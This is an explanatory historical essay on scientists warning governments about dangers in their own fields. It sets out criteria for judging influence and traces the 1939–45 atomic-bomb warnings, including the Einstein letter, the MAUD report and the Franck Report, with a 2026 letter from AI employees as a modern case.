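# When technical insiders warned governments about their own field, and what changed

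## What is an insider warning, and how can we tell whether it changed policy?

An insider warning is a message to a government from people who do the technical work of a field, saying that the field is becoming dangerous. Physicists wrote to President Franklin Roosevelt in 1939 about bombs made from uranium. Molecular biologists proposed limits on their own gene-splicing experiments in 1975, and virologists have argued since 2011 over experiments that could make viruses more contagious. In July 2026 more than a thousand employees of AI companies asked the US government to help control the speed of their own work. Governments acted after several of these warnings, but it is harder to tell whether they acted because of them.

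An insider is someone who does, or recently did, technical work in the field they warn about. A chemist who purified plutonium qualifies, but a retired general who fears nuclear war does not. A warning's channel is the route it takes to a decision-maker: a private meeting, an official committee, a petition, an open letter, a conference, testimony or a public resignation. The warner's institutional position includes their employer, rank, security clearance, any seat on an advisory body, and control over the activity in question. Framing is the kind of problem the warner describes, such as an enemy's lead, a laboratory accident, a moral wrong or human extinction. The request is the specific action the warner wants a government to take.

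News coverage can misstate what a warning requested, so it helps to read the original. ABC11 ran a wire story on the AI employees' letter under the headline *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026). The letter itself, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asked more narrowly for the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI research. Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities advance. The government could grant the request in full by supporting the development of these tools, without ever deciding to use them.

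The same letter shows that people in different positions can make the same request and frame it differently. It had 1,134 signatures on July 28, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026), and later reached 1,171. The signatories ranged from ordinary technical staff to Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, and all of them signed the same single sentence. In personal comments beneath the text, Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of a race that people must slow in order to survive, Dawn Song of Meta pointed to AI agents that find and exploit software flaws, and Christian Ryan of Anthropic pointed to the liberties of the free world.

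A warning to a government also differs from a protest to an employer. In 2018 thousands of Google employees asked their chief executive to drop a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage, and Google later let the contract lapse without any official having to change a rule. The employees had leverage because Google needed their labour, but in most of these cases the government does not need the insiders' labour. The distinction is less clear when the government is the employer, as it was in effect for the physicists of the Manhattan Project, the wartime American programme that built the atomic bomb.

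| Warning | Date | Request | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Einstein's letter, drafted with Leo Szilard | August 1939 | Keep in touch with physicists, secure uranium, speed up experiments | President Roosevelt |
| Franck Report | June 1945 | Demonstrate the bomb on empty land before any use in war; seek international control | Secretary of War Henry Stimson |
| Szilard petition | July 1945 | Do not bomb Japan unless it has refused publicly stated terms | President Truman |
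| Atomic scientists' lobbying | 1945–46 | Put civilians in charge of atomic energy | US Congress |
| General Advisory Committee report | October 1949 | No all-out programme for a hydrogen bomb | US Atomic Energy Commission |
| Pugwash conferences | From July 1957 | Limit nuclear weapons and tests | Governments, mainly through participants |
| Asilomar conference | February 1975 | Match laboratory safeguards to the risk of each gene-splicing experiment | National Academy of Sciences and National Institutes of Health (NIH) |
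| Cambridge Working Group statement | July 2014 | Curtail creation of potential pandemic pathogens until someone has assessed the risk | Public; no named addressee |
| Statement on AI extinction risk | May 2023 | Treat the risk as a global priority | Public; no named addressee |
| "Right to warn" letter | June 2024 | Let staff raise concerns about risk without retaliation | AI companies |
| *Pacing the Frontier* | July 2026 | Support an international effort to build tools for pacing | US government |

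Strictly speaking, the June 2024 letter is a protest to employers, but it belongs with the others because its writers wanted companies to let them warn regulators and the public.

### Grading what followed

Five levels cover what can happen after a warning.

- Ignored: nobody with power over the matter considers the request. Truman almost certainly did not see the Szilard petition before the bombing of Hiroshima.
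- Discussed: officials weigh the request and commit to nothing. They debated the 1949 advice against the hydrogen bomb for three months, and Truman then ordered the work to go ahead.
- Voluntary commitment: the people doing the work promise a limit that nobody can enforce, as seven AI companies did at the White House in July 2023.
- Binding rule: a government imposes a law, treaty, order or funding condition. In October 2014 the US government stopped funding certain gain-of-function experiments, which give an organism new or stronger properties; it lifted the halt in December 2017.
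- Binding rule that lasted: the rule is still in force ten years on, as the NIH's 1976 guidelines for gene-splicing research were.

The ten-year mark is arbitrary, and no rule on advanced AI is old enough yet to reach the top level. The scale also suits restrictions better than the requests of 1939, when physicists wanted a government to start something. For those requests, the nearest equivalent of a binding rule is a funded programme that officials had to carry out.

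### Four tests of influence

A high grade does not establish cause. Political scientists who study pressure groups met this problem early. Betsill and Corell (2001), in *NGO Influence in International Environmental Negotiations*, held that a group has influence when it intentionally passes on information that changes how negotiators behave. Researchers have tended to check only whether the group passed on information, not whether negotiators changed their behavior. Andresen and Gulbrandsen, writing on environmental groups and climate policy, complained that studies often confuse influence with access, activities or resources. A physicist who meets the president has access, and a letter with a thousand signatures is an activity, but either may leave policy unchanged.

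So each case needs four questions:

1. Did the decision-maker receive the warning, directly or through an adviser?
2. Did the decision come after it?
3. Do documents show officials using it?
4. Would officials have made the same decision without it?

Some of these questions test a claim of influence more strongly than others. The Spring 2014 issue of *Qualitative & Multi-Method Research* describes process tracing as the systematic study of evidence from within a single case to assess rival explanations of that case. Researchers who use this method sort evidence by what passing or failing a test would prove. Receipt and sequence are "hoop" tests. A claim of influence must pass them to remain plausible, but passing proves little, since officials receive many letters before they decide anything.

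Documents can provide a "smoking gun" test of whether a warning changed policy. A minute in which a minister adopts a scientist's proposal, or a draft rule that copies a conference report, strongly supports the claim that it did. Failing to find such a document weakens the claim but doesn't eliminate it, according to BetterEvaluation, a reference site on evaluation methods. This distinction is important when the advice may have been given by telephone and left no written record.

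No document settles the fourth question, because it concerns something that did not happen, but there are ways to narrow it. *Introduction* (Haas, 1992), the opening essay of a journal issue on experts and international policy, recommends tracing what the experts did, identifying the credible alternatives that their influence ruled out, and then looking for other explanations of the decision. It also recommends comparing governments the experts had advised with governments they had not, and the period before the advice with the period after. If a country without any such warning adopted the same rule in the same year, the warning probably mattered less than the insiders who gave it believed.

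The nuclear test moratorium of 1958 is a useful test case. In January of that year the American chemist Linus Pauling gave the United Nations a petition, signed by more than 9,000 scientists, calling for an international agreement to stop testing nuclear bombs. (Pauling did not design weapons and was not strictly an insider, but the same reasoning applies.) In August President Dwight Eisenhower offered to suspend American tests for a year and negotiate. The offer came seven months after the petition, which suggests that the petition influenced him, and Eisenhower certainly knew of the campaign. At a press conference in June 1957, after an earlier American version of the appeal, he said that some of the scientists seemed to be outside their own field.

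Eisenhower's announcement suggests a different cause. A conference of Western and Soviet-bloc experts in Geneva had just concluded that a network of monitoring posts could detect most tests, and Eisenhower began by welcoming that result. The Soviet Union had announced a halt to its own tests in March, which put pressure on Washington regardless of what Pauling did. The petition meets the criteria of receipt and sequence, but the announcement contains no evidence of its influence, and it looks doubtful on the fourth question. A defender of Pauling can answer that the petition had an indirect effect because it helped turn foreign opinion against testing, and foreign opinion worried the administration. That may be true, but it needs separate documentary evidence.

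### Three accounts of who gets heard

Haas argued that leaders faced with a hole in the ozone layer or a new kind of weapon cannot work out their own interests without technical help, so they turn to what he called an epistemic community. This is a network of recognised experts who share values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards for judging evidence, and a policy aim. Leaders often seek this help after a crisis. In his view, experts get heard when they agree with one another, hold seats on advisory and regulatory bodies, and speak on a subject so new that leaders have no settled opinion. When the evidence is ambiguous and the experts split into factions, Haas observed, politics tends to decide the matter.

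It is unclear how much agreement the theory needs. Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, credited an American epistemic community with a key role in spreading the idea of nuclear arms control, but found that it was really several factions with common ground against shared rivals. Haas himself raised a deeper objection, that leaders may defer only to advice that helps them do what they already intended. He noted that earlier research had found scientists' influence on American policy to be slight and transitory at best. This objection restates the fourth test, and it is hardest to answer when the insiders appear to have won.

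The political scientist John Kingdon, in a 1984 book on how issues reach the US government's agenda, gave more weight to timing than to expertise. *Multiple streams analysis* (Cairney and Zahariadis, 2016) describes his scheme, in which attention to problems, the drafting of solutions and the political will to act run as three separate streams, and large changes come when all three meet in a short "policy window". Attention shifts abruptly from one problem to the next, while a workable proposal may circulate and be revised for years before officials find it affordable and acceptable. The solution therefore usually has to exist before attention reaches the problem. In Kingdon's phrase, "advocates lie in wait in and around government with their solutions at hand".

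The person who influences policy is then the one who has a finished proposal ready on the day of the accident. Petridou, Sparf and colleagues, in *Policy Entrepreneurs, Crises, and Policy Change*, describe such "policy entrepreneurs" as necessary for the streams to join. On this theory, an insider who can describe a danger vividly but has no draft rule would get a hearing and little else. The theory's weakness is that anyone can find a window in hindsight, because every successful proposal arrived when success was possible. Cairney and Zahariadis cite a count of 311 serious applications of the framework between 2000 and 2014, but they also asked whether researchers can get past a flexible metaphor and identify what each stream causes.

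In a 1970 book, the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that unhappy members of an organisation can leave (exit) or complain from within (voice). He used "loyalty" for the attachment that keeps people from leaving too soon and gives them a reason to complain. Voice has the most influence when management believes the complainer might leave and would be hard to replace, which in this theory gives an advantage to senior people who are still inside. Hirschman later decided that he had underestimated voice, and added that people with nowhere else to go may use it with particular energy.

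Evidence from US officials suggests that resigning in protest harms a government career, but it doesn't show whether resigning changes policy. The Intercept's *Should officials resign when the government goes crazy* (2017) cites a 1975 study of high-level resignations between 1900 and 1970. Only 34 involved a public protest, and only one of those officials ever returned to an equal or higher government post. George Kenney, who left the State Department in 1992 over American policy in Bosnia, made the front pages but still advised later dissenters to stay: "Nobody is going to listen to you." He thought that only someone quite senior would be noticed. An AI researcher who resigns from a company is in a different position, because the researcher isn't leaving the government they want to persuade, and the resignation becomes a way to address it.

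The theories sometimes make different predictions about the same person. According to both Haas and Kingdon, an unknown committee member who has a draft regulation ready when a laboratory leaks should do well. A famous engineer who resigns in a quiet month, with no proposal and half the profession in disagreement, should do badly according to both, but might still frighten an employer in the way Hirschman described. An advocate who has a bill ready but no scientific consensus behind it has a better chance under Kingdon's theory than under Haas's.

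### What the record leaves out

About a dozen warnings across 87 years are too few for statistical analysis, and they are not independent, because later insiders knew the earlier stories and borrowed from them. Will Yager of Anthropic, for example, compared AI to splitting the atom when commenting on *Pacing the Frontier*. If two groups chose the same channel for their warnings, the second may have copied the first.

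The cases are also famous, which creates selection bias because a warning's outcome can affect whether anyone hears about it. Historians write about warnings that preceded a great decision or a great catastrophe. They rarely write about the engineer whose memo was filed away, or the specialist who warned of a danger that never existed. Successes can also go unrecorded, if an official quietly cancelled a project and nothing went wrong. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, found that most research on Haas's idea had kept narrowly to groups of scientists and to single cases, so the academic literature does little to correct this bias.

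Scientists wrote memoirs, gave interviews and saved their letters, but people who recall a historic decision tend to overstate their own part in it. Officials had reasons to remember the warnings as less influential than they were, since few politicians like to admit that a petition swayed them. A diary entry or minute from the week of the decision is better evidence than either side's recollection thirty years later.

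Private advice is the hardest to trace. Committees keep minutes and open letters are published, but a conversation with a minister after dinner may leave no record. The third test therefore favours formal and public channels over informal ones that may have worked better. The evidence is even thinner for the AI cases, because many of the internal government papers from 2026 will stay closed for years. Until they open, anyone asking whether officials used the employees' letter has to rely largely on public statements, leaks and the order of events.

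## How did physicists persuade governments to take the atomic bomb seriously in 1939 to 1941?

Between 1939 and 1941 a small group of physicists, many of them refugees from fascism, persuaded the American and British governments that a uranium bomb might be possible and that Germany might build one first. Historians can judge the influence of these early warnings far better than that of the most recent ones, because governments opened most of their papers on the bomb's origins decades ago. One of the physicists, the Hungarian Leo Szilard, also contributed to the Franck Report and the petition of 1945, neither of which stopped the bombing of Japan. His earlier success was smaller than its reputation suggests, but it is a useful standard for judging the later failure.

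### Szilard looks for a channel

In January 1939 Szilard learned that chemists in Berlin had split the uranium nucleus, a process called fission. If each split released neutrons, these might split further nuclei in a chain reaction and release enormous energy. In *America 1938 through November 1940*, recollections he taped about twenty years later, Szilard described asking the physicist Enrico Fermi to keep any such result secret. Fermi thought a chain reaction was a remote possibility, perhaps ten per cent. Their colleague Isidor Rabi answered that ten per cent is not remote "if it means that we may die of it". Szilard, who was living in New York without a post, borrowed $2,000 from an inventor he knew, rented some radium, and detected the neutrons on March 3. The secrecy ended soon afterwards, when Frédéric Joliot-Curie published similar results in Paris.

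The Navy showed little interest. Fermi briefed one of its committees that spring in cautious terms. Afterward, a Navy adviser named Ross Gunn telephoned a colleague to ask whether Fermi was a Fascist. When Szilard asked Gunn for research money in July, Gunn replied that the Navy had almost no way to provide it.

Szilard's appeal to the president grew out of a plan he made with Eugene Wigner, another Hungarian physicist, to warn Belgium against selling Germany uranium from the Congo. Szilard remembered that Albert Einstein knew the Belgian queen, so the two men visited him on Long Island, where he was on holiday. Einstein had not heard that a chain reaction was possible, but he saw the implications at once and agreed to write to a Belgian minister. Szilard felt uneasy about the plan and consulted a refugee economist, who sent him to Alexander Sachs, an adviser to the Lehman Corporation with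 access to Roosevelt. Sachs thought it would be useless to approach any government department, but he offered to deliver a letter from Einstein to the president in person.

Szilard drafted a long and a short version of a letter to President Roosevelt, unsure how much he would read, and Einstein signed the long one. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) reproduces the text, dated August 2, 1939. Einstein expected uranium to become a new source of energy and called powerful bombs "conceivable -- though much less certain". He imagined a boat carrying one into a port, and noted that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had seized. He suggested that Roosevelt choose someone to keep in touch with the physicists, secure a supply of ore and help speed up the experiments, if necessary with private money. According to Szilard, the group wanted the government's approval more than its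 money.

### A committee and $6,000

War broke out in Europe before Sachs could get an appointment, and he did not see Roosevelt until October 11. According to the Nuclear Museum's *The Einstein-Szilard Letter* (2017), he presented his own summary, which covered power and medicine before bombs. Roosevelt replied that Sachs wanted "to see the Nazis don't blow us up" and told an aide that this required action. According to the Department of Energy's *Einstein's Letter (1939)*, however, Roosevelt worried about finding the money and became convinced only over breakfast the next day.

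Roosevelt's next step is better documented. On October 19, 1939, he wrote to Einstein that he had found the material "of such import that I have convened a Board" (*President Roosevelt's response to Dr. Einstein*). The board, called the Advisory Committee on Uranium, consisted of Lyman Briggs, director of the National Bureau of Standards, and one officer each from the Army and Navy. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the official account of 1945, lists Szilard, Wigner, Sachs and the physicist Edward Teller among those who joined them at the first meeting, on October 21.

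Szilard remembered the Army's representative, Colonel Adamson, explaining at length that it takes two wars to find out whether a new weapon is any good, and that morale, rather than weapons, wins wars. Wigner replied politely that, if so, perhaps someone should cut the Army's budget. Adamson then told them they could have their money, which came to $6,000, mostly for graphite.

Months of silence followed. By Szilard's account, nobody in the United States ran an experiment aimed at a chain reaction in natural uranium between the end of June 1939 and the spring of 1940. To put pressure on the government, he sent a paper on chain reactions to a physics journal in February, and Einstein warned the White House, through Sachs, that Szilard would publish unless it took an interest. Roosevelt called for another meeting, the committee asked Szilard to hold the paper back, and the $6,000 arrived. According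 to the Nuclear Museum, the committee also gained momentum from news that April of a large uranium programme at the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute in Germany.

The physicists' nationality then became an obstacle. The committee appointed those most involved to a technical subcommittee, but the committee's chairman dissolved it at its first meeting. He feared a Congressional investigation if the government spent half a million dollars on the advice of foreigners and recent citizens and the chain reaction failed. Szilard and Fermi were not yet citizens. Einstein, whose name had given the letter weight, could not get a security clearance in 1940 because officials distrusted his pacifism. Work stalled for about six months, until a reorganisation put uranium research under the engineer Vannevar Bush, head of a new defence research committee, and Columbia University received a contract for $40,000.

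### A pound of uranium

Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugees from Austria and Germany, were working at the University of Birmingham in early 1940. Security rules kept them out of the radar research that occupied much of their department, which left them free to think about uranium. Physicists had generally thought that a bomb would need tons of the metal. Frisch and Peierls estimated that about a pound would be enough if it were nearly pure uranium-235, a rare form of uranium. Their estimate was far too low, but it made the bomb seem like something a country could build before the war ended.

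Frisch and Peierls (1940) wrote one part of *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940* for readers who were not physicists. They estimated that the bomb would explode with the force of about 1,000 tons of dynamite and warned that no shelter would protect people effectively. They argued that if Germany had such a weapon, the best reply would be the threat of another, so Britain should start production at once, "even if it is not intended to use the bomb". They admitted that they had no evidence of a German project and told officials how to look for one, such as by tracing uranium purchases and the movements of a particular Munich chemist. Their one real uncertainty was the critical size, and they proposed experiments to settle it. An official who doubted them could therefore fund the experiments without committing to a bomb.

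Peierls typed the paper himself, and neither he nor Frisch knew whom to give it to, according to the Linda Hall Library's *Rudolf Peierls*. They gave it to their head of department, the Australian physicist Mark Oliphant, who passed it to Sir Henry Tizard, chairman of the government's scientific committee on air warfare. A British committee on atomic energy was about to disband, but the government reconstituted it as the MAUD Committee, a code name, and at first excluded Frisch and Peierls from its discussions because of their origins.

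The MAUD Committee (1941) said it began "with more skepticism than belief". It spent more than a year on experiments and cost estimates, and its report in the summer of 1941 gave officials figures they could plan with. A plant that could supply three bombs a month would cost about £5 million, and the chemical company ICI thought that material for the first bomb could be ready by the end of 1943. The committee recommended giving the work the highest priority and collaborating more closely with the Americans, whose research, it noted, had mostly been on producing power.

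Winston Churchill's scientific adviser, Lord Cherwell, who had employed Szilard at Oxford until 1938, supported the project. Churchill told his military chiefs in a minute that "we must not stand in the path of improvement", according to his 1945 statement, reprinted among the Manhattan Project's press releases. The chiefs recommended immediate action with maximum priority, and the government set up a directorate under the cover name Tube Alloys.

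### From Oliphant to Roosevelt

Britain had been sending its findings to Washington since about March 1941 and hearing nothing back, so Oliphant flew over in August to find out why. He discovered that Briggs "had put the reports in his safe" (Oliphant's words, quoted by the Nuclear Museum) without showing them to the rest of the Uranium Committee. Roosevelt had created the committee in response to Einstein's letter, and it was now delaying the project.

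Oliphant took the case for the bomb directly to Fermi, to James Conant, who was Bush's deputy, and to Ernest Lawrence, the most influential experimental physicist in California. His instructions allowed him to share secrets only with people already cleared to hear them, the Nuclear Museum reports, but he talked to Lawrence in front of J. Robert Oppenheimer, who knew nothing of the project. Holden (2018) concludes in *The Indiscretion of Mark Oliphant* that Oliphant breached secrecy to speed up the joint effort.

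Bush met Roosevelt and Vice President Henry Wallace on October 9, 1941. The Department of Energy's *A Tentative Decision to Build the Bomb* records that he summarised the British findings, discussed cost and time, and stressed the uncertainty. Roosevelt told him to find out as fast as possible whether a bomb could be built and at what price, but not to begin production without further permission. An American review under the physicist Arthur Compton confirmed the main British conclusions in November. On January 19, 1942, six weeks after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, Roosevelt returned the review with a handwritten "OK".

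### Which warning caused which decision

Einstein's letter clearly caused the Uranium Committee. Roosevelt set the committee up within eight days of hearing from Sachs, and in his reply he gave the letter's contents as his reason, which is about as direct as this kind of evidence gets. It is hard to see who else would have raised uranium with him that month. But the result hardly rises above "discussed" on the scale used here, because the committee consisted of three officials who met occasionally and controlled very little money.

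The documentary evidence favours the British report as the explanation for the decision of October 1941. Bush (1942), in *Bush’s Letter to Roosevelt*, reminded the president that he had presented research "in this country and Great Britain" on the day of the decision and had acted on the president's instructions ever since. Comparing the periods before and after the British work, as Haas recommends, supports the same conclusion. In Britain, a committee that was about to close became the start of a national programme. In the United States, Compton, in *Report of the Uranium Committee*, warned in May 1941 against letting an enemy be first to put fission to military use, but he hardly expected bombs before 1945, and no rush to build one followed. The British figures arrived over the next few months, and his committee then endorsed a bomb project. Other things changed that summer, including the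 German invasion of the Soviet Union, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Historians disagree about how much credit Einstein deserves. The Nuclear Museum has "no doubt" that his letter was vital. Katja Grace, who studied Szilard's career for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group concerned with the risks of AI, found that the Uranium Committee does not appear to have caused the later acceleration, according to MIRI's *New report* (2015). The physicist Cameron Reed, in the American Nuclear Society's *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum*, rates the British paper's impact as equal to that of the letter. The letter did lead to funding for the first graphite at Columbia, and it made Roosevelt familiar with the subject two years before Bush arrived. Grace's conclusion still fits the evidence best, because Bush's organisation took charge of military research in June 1940, when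 many of the country's best physicists were already studying fission, and it would probably have taken up uranium research without Einstein's help.

Oliphant's role is also easy to exaggerate. He won over Lawrence and may have saved the Americans some weeks, but the British findings could have reached the president without him. Charles Lauritsen, an American physicist, had attended a MAUD committee meeting in July and told Bush about it, and the committee's chairman gave Conant the final report on October 3. The report did not produce the Manhattan Project by itself either, since large-scale funding came only after Pearl Harbor.

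### Why officials listened

Fear of a German lead appears in every one of these papers, so it cannot explain why some did better than others. German scientists used the same argument when Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth told their own army in April 1939 that the first country to use nuclear explosives would have an unsurpassable advantage. Yet Gosling (1999), in *The Manhattan Project*, judges that Germany was little nearer to a bomb at the end of the war than at the beginning. The danger that moved Roosevelt was therefore much smaller than the physicists believed. Einstein later said that he "would have never lifted a finger" if he had known the Germans would fail, as quoted in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Virtual Tour*.

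Numbers made more of a difference. Einstein could tell Roosevelt only that a bomb of unknown size was conceivable, which led to an inquiry, whereas the MAUD Committee's estimates of cost and timing led to a programme. The later intermediaries were also better placed to help. Sachs had access to the president but no technical standing or office, so he could do little after delivering the message except repeat it. Tizard, Cherwell and Bush could judge the physics and held positions from which they could keep pressing the case.

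All of them were also asking governments at war, or preparing for it, to acquire a more powerful weapon. Frisch and Peierls made a less welcome point in the same memorandum in which they asked for production to start. Because the wind would spread radioactive material, they wrote, the bomb would probably kill a great many civilians wherever Britain used it, which "may make it unsuitable as a weapon" for the British. Sixteen months later, the MAUD Committee's report listed the bomb's "large moral effect", meaning its effect on enemy morale, among the reasons to build it.

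## Why did the Franck Report and the Szilard petition not stop the bombing of Japan?

By the spring of 1945 Germany was close to defeat, and a German atomic bomb was no longer a pressing fear. Some of the scientists who had built the American bomb now asked their government to hold it back. In June the Franck Report, written by a committee in Chicago, proposed that the United States first show the bomb to the world on empty land. In July Szilard and dozens of colleagues petitioned President Harry Truman not to use it on Japan unless Japan had refused publicly stated terms. American aircraft bombed Hiroshima on August 6 and Nagasaki on August 9. The main argument of the Franck Report had reached senior officials but had not convinced them. The Army kept the petition from the officials making the decision, though it is often said to have withheld both papers.

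### Bohr's attempt in 1944

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr had made a similar case to Churchill and Roosevelt in person a year earlier. Bohr had escaped from occupied Denmark in 1943 and advised the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos. He expected the Soviet Union to build its own bomb after the war no matter what anyone did. He thought the best chance of preventing an arms race was to tell Stalin about the project while the Soviet Union was still an ally, and to open talks on controlling the weapon before anyone used it.

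Churchill saw Bohr in London in May 1944 and spent much of the meeting arguing with Cherwell. Roosevelt, whom Bohr reached through the Supreme Court justice Felix Frankfurter, met him for more than an hour in August, and Bohr came away encouraged. About three weeks later, Roosevelt and Churchill met at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park, New York, and initialled a secret memorandum. They wrote in *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* that the suggestion of telling the world about the project, with a view to international control, "is not accepted". They agreed that the bomb "might perhaps, after mature consideration, be used against the Japanese", with a warning that the bombardment would continue until Japan surrendered. They also called for enquiries into Bohr to make sure he leaked nothing to the Russians.

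No scientist who opposed using the bomb in 1945 had anything like Bohr's access, and that access led only to an investigation of him. Roosevelt's own advisers did not share the suspicion. *Bush's Memo of Conference* records that Bush and Cherwell both vouched for Bohr's importance to the work a few days after Hyde Park. According to a *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (1944), General Leslie Groves, the Army officer in charge of the Manhattan Project, also saw little danger that Bohr would be indiscreet about the more secret matters. But Bush summarised the ideas under discussion as immediate disclosure, a threat against Germany, and British and American control after the war. If he meant Bohr's ideas, he had them nearly backwards, since Bohr wanted to include the Soviet Union in postwar control.

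The argument about an arms race soon reached the War Department by a more regular route, in a memorandum that Bush and Conant sent to Secretary of War Henry Stimson on September 30, 1944. The memorandum is included in *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II* (Burr, 2005), a collection of declassified documents with commentary. Bush and Conant warned Stimson that secrecy had limits, that a global arms race might follow, and that preventing one would need international inspection. Stimson therefore had the main premise of the Franck Report more than eight months before Franck's committee wrote it.

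Roosevelt and Churchill's Hyde Park memorandum probably had little effect on what followed. After Roosevelt died in April 1945, American officials could not find an authenticated copy, and an editorial note to the State Department's text of the memorandum records that Stimson had to ask the British for one.

### Szilard and the Interim Committee

Szilard had planned to see Roosevelt too, with another letter from Einstein to introduce him, but the president died first. Truman's staff instead sent him to James Byrnes, a former senator who was about to become secretary of state. Szilard visited Byrnes in South Carolina on May 28, 1945, with the chemist Harold Urey and Walter Bartky, an assistant director of the Chicago laboratory. Szilard brought a memorandum warning that using the bomb could start an arms race with the Soviet Union.

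By Szilard's later account, Byrnes answered that Congress would want to know what it had got for its two billion dollars. Byrnes had also heard from Groves that there was no uranium in Russia, and he thought the bomb might make the Soviet Union more manageable in Eastern Europe. Szilard left more worried than when he arrived. Byrnes recalled in his memoirs that Szilard's manner and his wish to help make policy had left a bad impression.

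Three days later Byrnes attended a meeting of the Interim Committee, which Stimson had set up that month to advise on the bomb. Gosling lists its other members as Bush, Conant, the physicist Karl Compton, Under Secretary of the Navy Ralph Bard and Assistant Secretary of State William Clayton. Arthur Compton (Karl's brother), Fermi, Lawrence and Oppenheimer made up its Scientific Panel. According to the Nuclear Museum, Stimson's department created the panel partly to appease scientists who were growing unhappy about military use of the bomb, and told the four men they could tell their staff that the committee existed.

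On May 31 the committee agreed that the best target would be a vital war plant "closely surrounded by workers' houses". The group discussed a demonstration over lunch, which falls in a gap between 1:15 and 2:15 in the official notes reproduced by Burr. Lawrence wrote that August that they had talked about it for perhaps ten minutes. Those present objected that the bomb might fail, that the Japanese might attack the aircraft or move prisoners of war into the area, and that a harmless explosion would not impress the men who had to surrender. The next day the committee recommended using the bomb on Japan as soon as possible and without warning.

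### What the Franck Report argued

Compton's June 2 briefing to the staff of the Metallurgical Laboratory, the project's Chicago branch, set off "a flurry of activity", according to *The Franck Report and Its Critics*. The laboratory had done most of its part in making the bomb. Arms Control Wonk's *The Franck Report* (2011) notes that the scientists there had more time and distance for second thoughts than their colleagues at Los Alamos. Some people discussed giving up the test explosion in New Mexico, according to CERN Courier.

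Seven men signed the report of June 11. James Franck, the chairman, was a German refugee with a Nobel Prize in physics. The others were the physicists Szilard, Donald Hughes and J. C. Stearns, the chemists Glenn Seaborg and Eugene Rabinowitch, and a physician, J. J. Nickson. Rabinowitch drafted the report and later credited Franck and Szilard with its emphasis on not using the bomb against Japan. Stearns apparently also attended a May 10 meeting of the Target Committee, the group choosing which Japanese cities to bomb. The committee's summary (Target Committee, 1945) lists a Dr. Stearns among those present.

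Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) began *The Franck Report* by admitting that they had no authority on national policy. They wrote because they knew of a danger "of which the rest of mankind is unaware". They then considered the ways the United States might hope to stay safe in a world with nuclear weapons, and rejected each one.

The Franck Report argued that secrecy would not work for long, because Soviet physicists had understood the basic facts in 1940 and could retrace the American steps within a few years. Nor could the United States corner the world's uranium, since the Soviet Union covered a fifth of the earth's land and was unlikely to have none. Byrnes had just told Szilard that it had none. American industry could build more and better bombs than anyone else, but a larger stockpile would not prevent a surprise attack. An enemy who feared being outgunned might strike first, and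 American cities were unusually crowded targets. Without an international agreement, the only protection the report identified was to scatter the country's industry and the population of its large cities.

The Franck Report predicted that a nuclear arms race would begin "not later than the morning after our first demonstration" of the weapon. It estimated that other countries might need three or four years to overcome the American lead, and eight to ten to draw level. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

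The Franck Report argued that only an international agreement could prevent a nuclear arms race, and that the first use of the bomb mattered because such an agreement needed trust. Other countries would be unlikely to trust a nation that had secretly built such a weapon, used it without warning, and then proposed to abolish it. Franck and his colleagues compared the bomb with poison gas, which the United States had stockpiled but not used, and which the public did not want it to use even to shorten the war. They suggested demonstrating the bomb to representatives of the United Nations "on the desert or a barren island". They did not rule out bombing Japan afterwards, perhaps after an ultimatum, if the United Nations and American public opinion approved.

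The Franck Report also argued that if an agreement was impossible, the United States should put off even a demonstration, because every month of delay would lengthen its lead before others joined the race in earnest. The report said this conclusion held "quite independently of any humanitarian considerations".

Most of the Franck Report argues this way. It mentions the indiscriminate killing of civilians, but mainly as something that would damage the United States' reputation. Army censors crossed out and typed over one sharper sentence, though it too was about how other countries would react. Wellerstein (2012), in *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)*, found an original in the National Archives and made out the words, which apparently expressed a fear that other nations would see the United States "as a nascent Germany". Only the word "nascent" was uncertain.

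The Franck Report's strategic argument suited its audience, but it gave busy readers two opposite recommendations, to demonstrate the bomb if Stalin would negotiate and to hide it if he would not. Choosing between them required a political forecast of the kind the scientists had said they were not qualified to make. The report also offered little on how to end the war. The scientists doubted that the first bombs would break Japan's will, since air raids had already burned its largest cities, but they did not explain why an explosion on an island would do better.

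### Who read it

Franck took the report to Washington on June 12. One of Stimson's aides falsely told him that the secretary was out of town, so he left it with an assistant, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017). Compton attached a covering note that urged Stimson to study the report but criticised it for not mentioning "the probable net saving of many lives" from using the bomb. He wrote that it also left out the risk that, if the bomb was not used, the world would have no adequate warning of what another war would bring. The first criticism was not quite fair, because the committee had twice weighed the saving of American lives and judged that long-term losses might be greater, though it had offered no estimate of either.

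The Scientific Panel answered four days later in *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues, 1945). The panel told Stimson that scientists disagreed. Some wanted "a purely technical demonstration" because they feared that military use would weaken the American position in later negotiations. Others favored military use because they hoped it would save American lives, and they cared more about preventing war than about eliminating one weapon. The panel sided with the second group, writing that "we can propose no technical demonstration likely to bring an end to the war" and that it saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". Its four members added that scientists had "no claim to special competence" in political or military problems.

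They also recommended telling Britain, the Soviet Union, France and China about the weapon before using it, and asking for suggestions on cooperation. On June 21 the Interim Committee reaffirmed its advice to bomb an urban and industrial target at the earliest opportunity. It adopted a smaller version of the panel's proposal to inform other countries, advising Truman to mention the project to Stalin at the coming Allied conference in Potsdam. Truman did so on July 24, in a passing remark about a new weapon of unusual force, which was far less than Bohr had wanted.

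There is no proof that Stimson read the Franck Report itself, but on June 26 his assistant George Harrison sent him a memorandum, included in Burr's collection, that summarised its basic arguments. The panel had also described these arguments, accurately enough, and rejected them. The report therefore rates as "discussed" on the outcome scale. There is no sign that it reached Truman.

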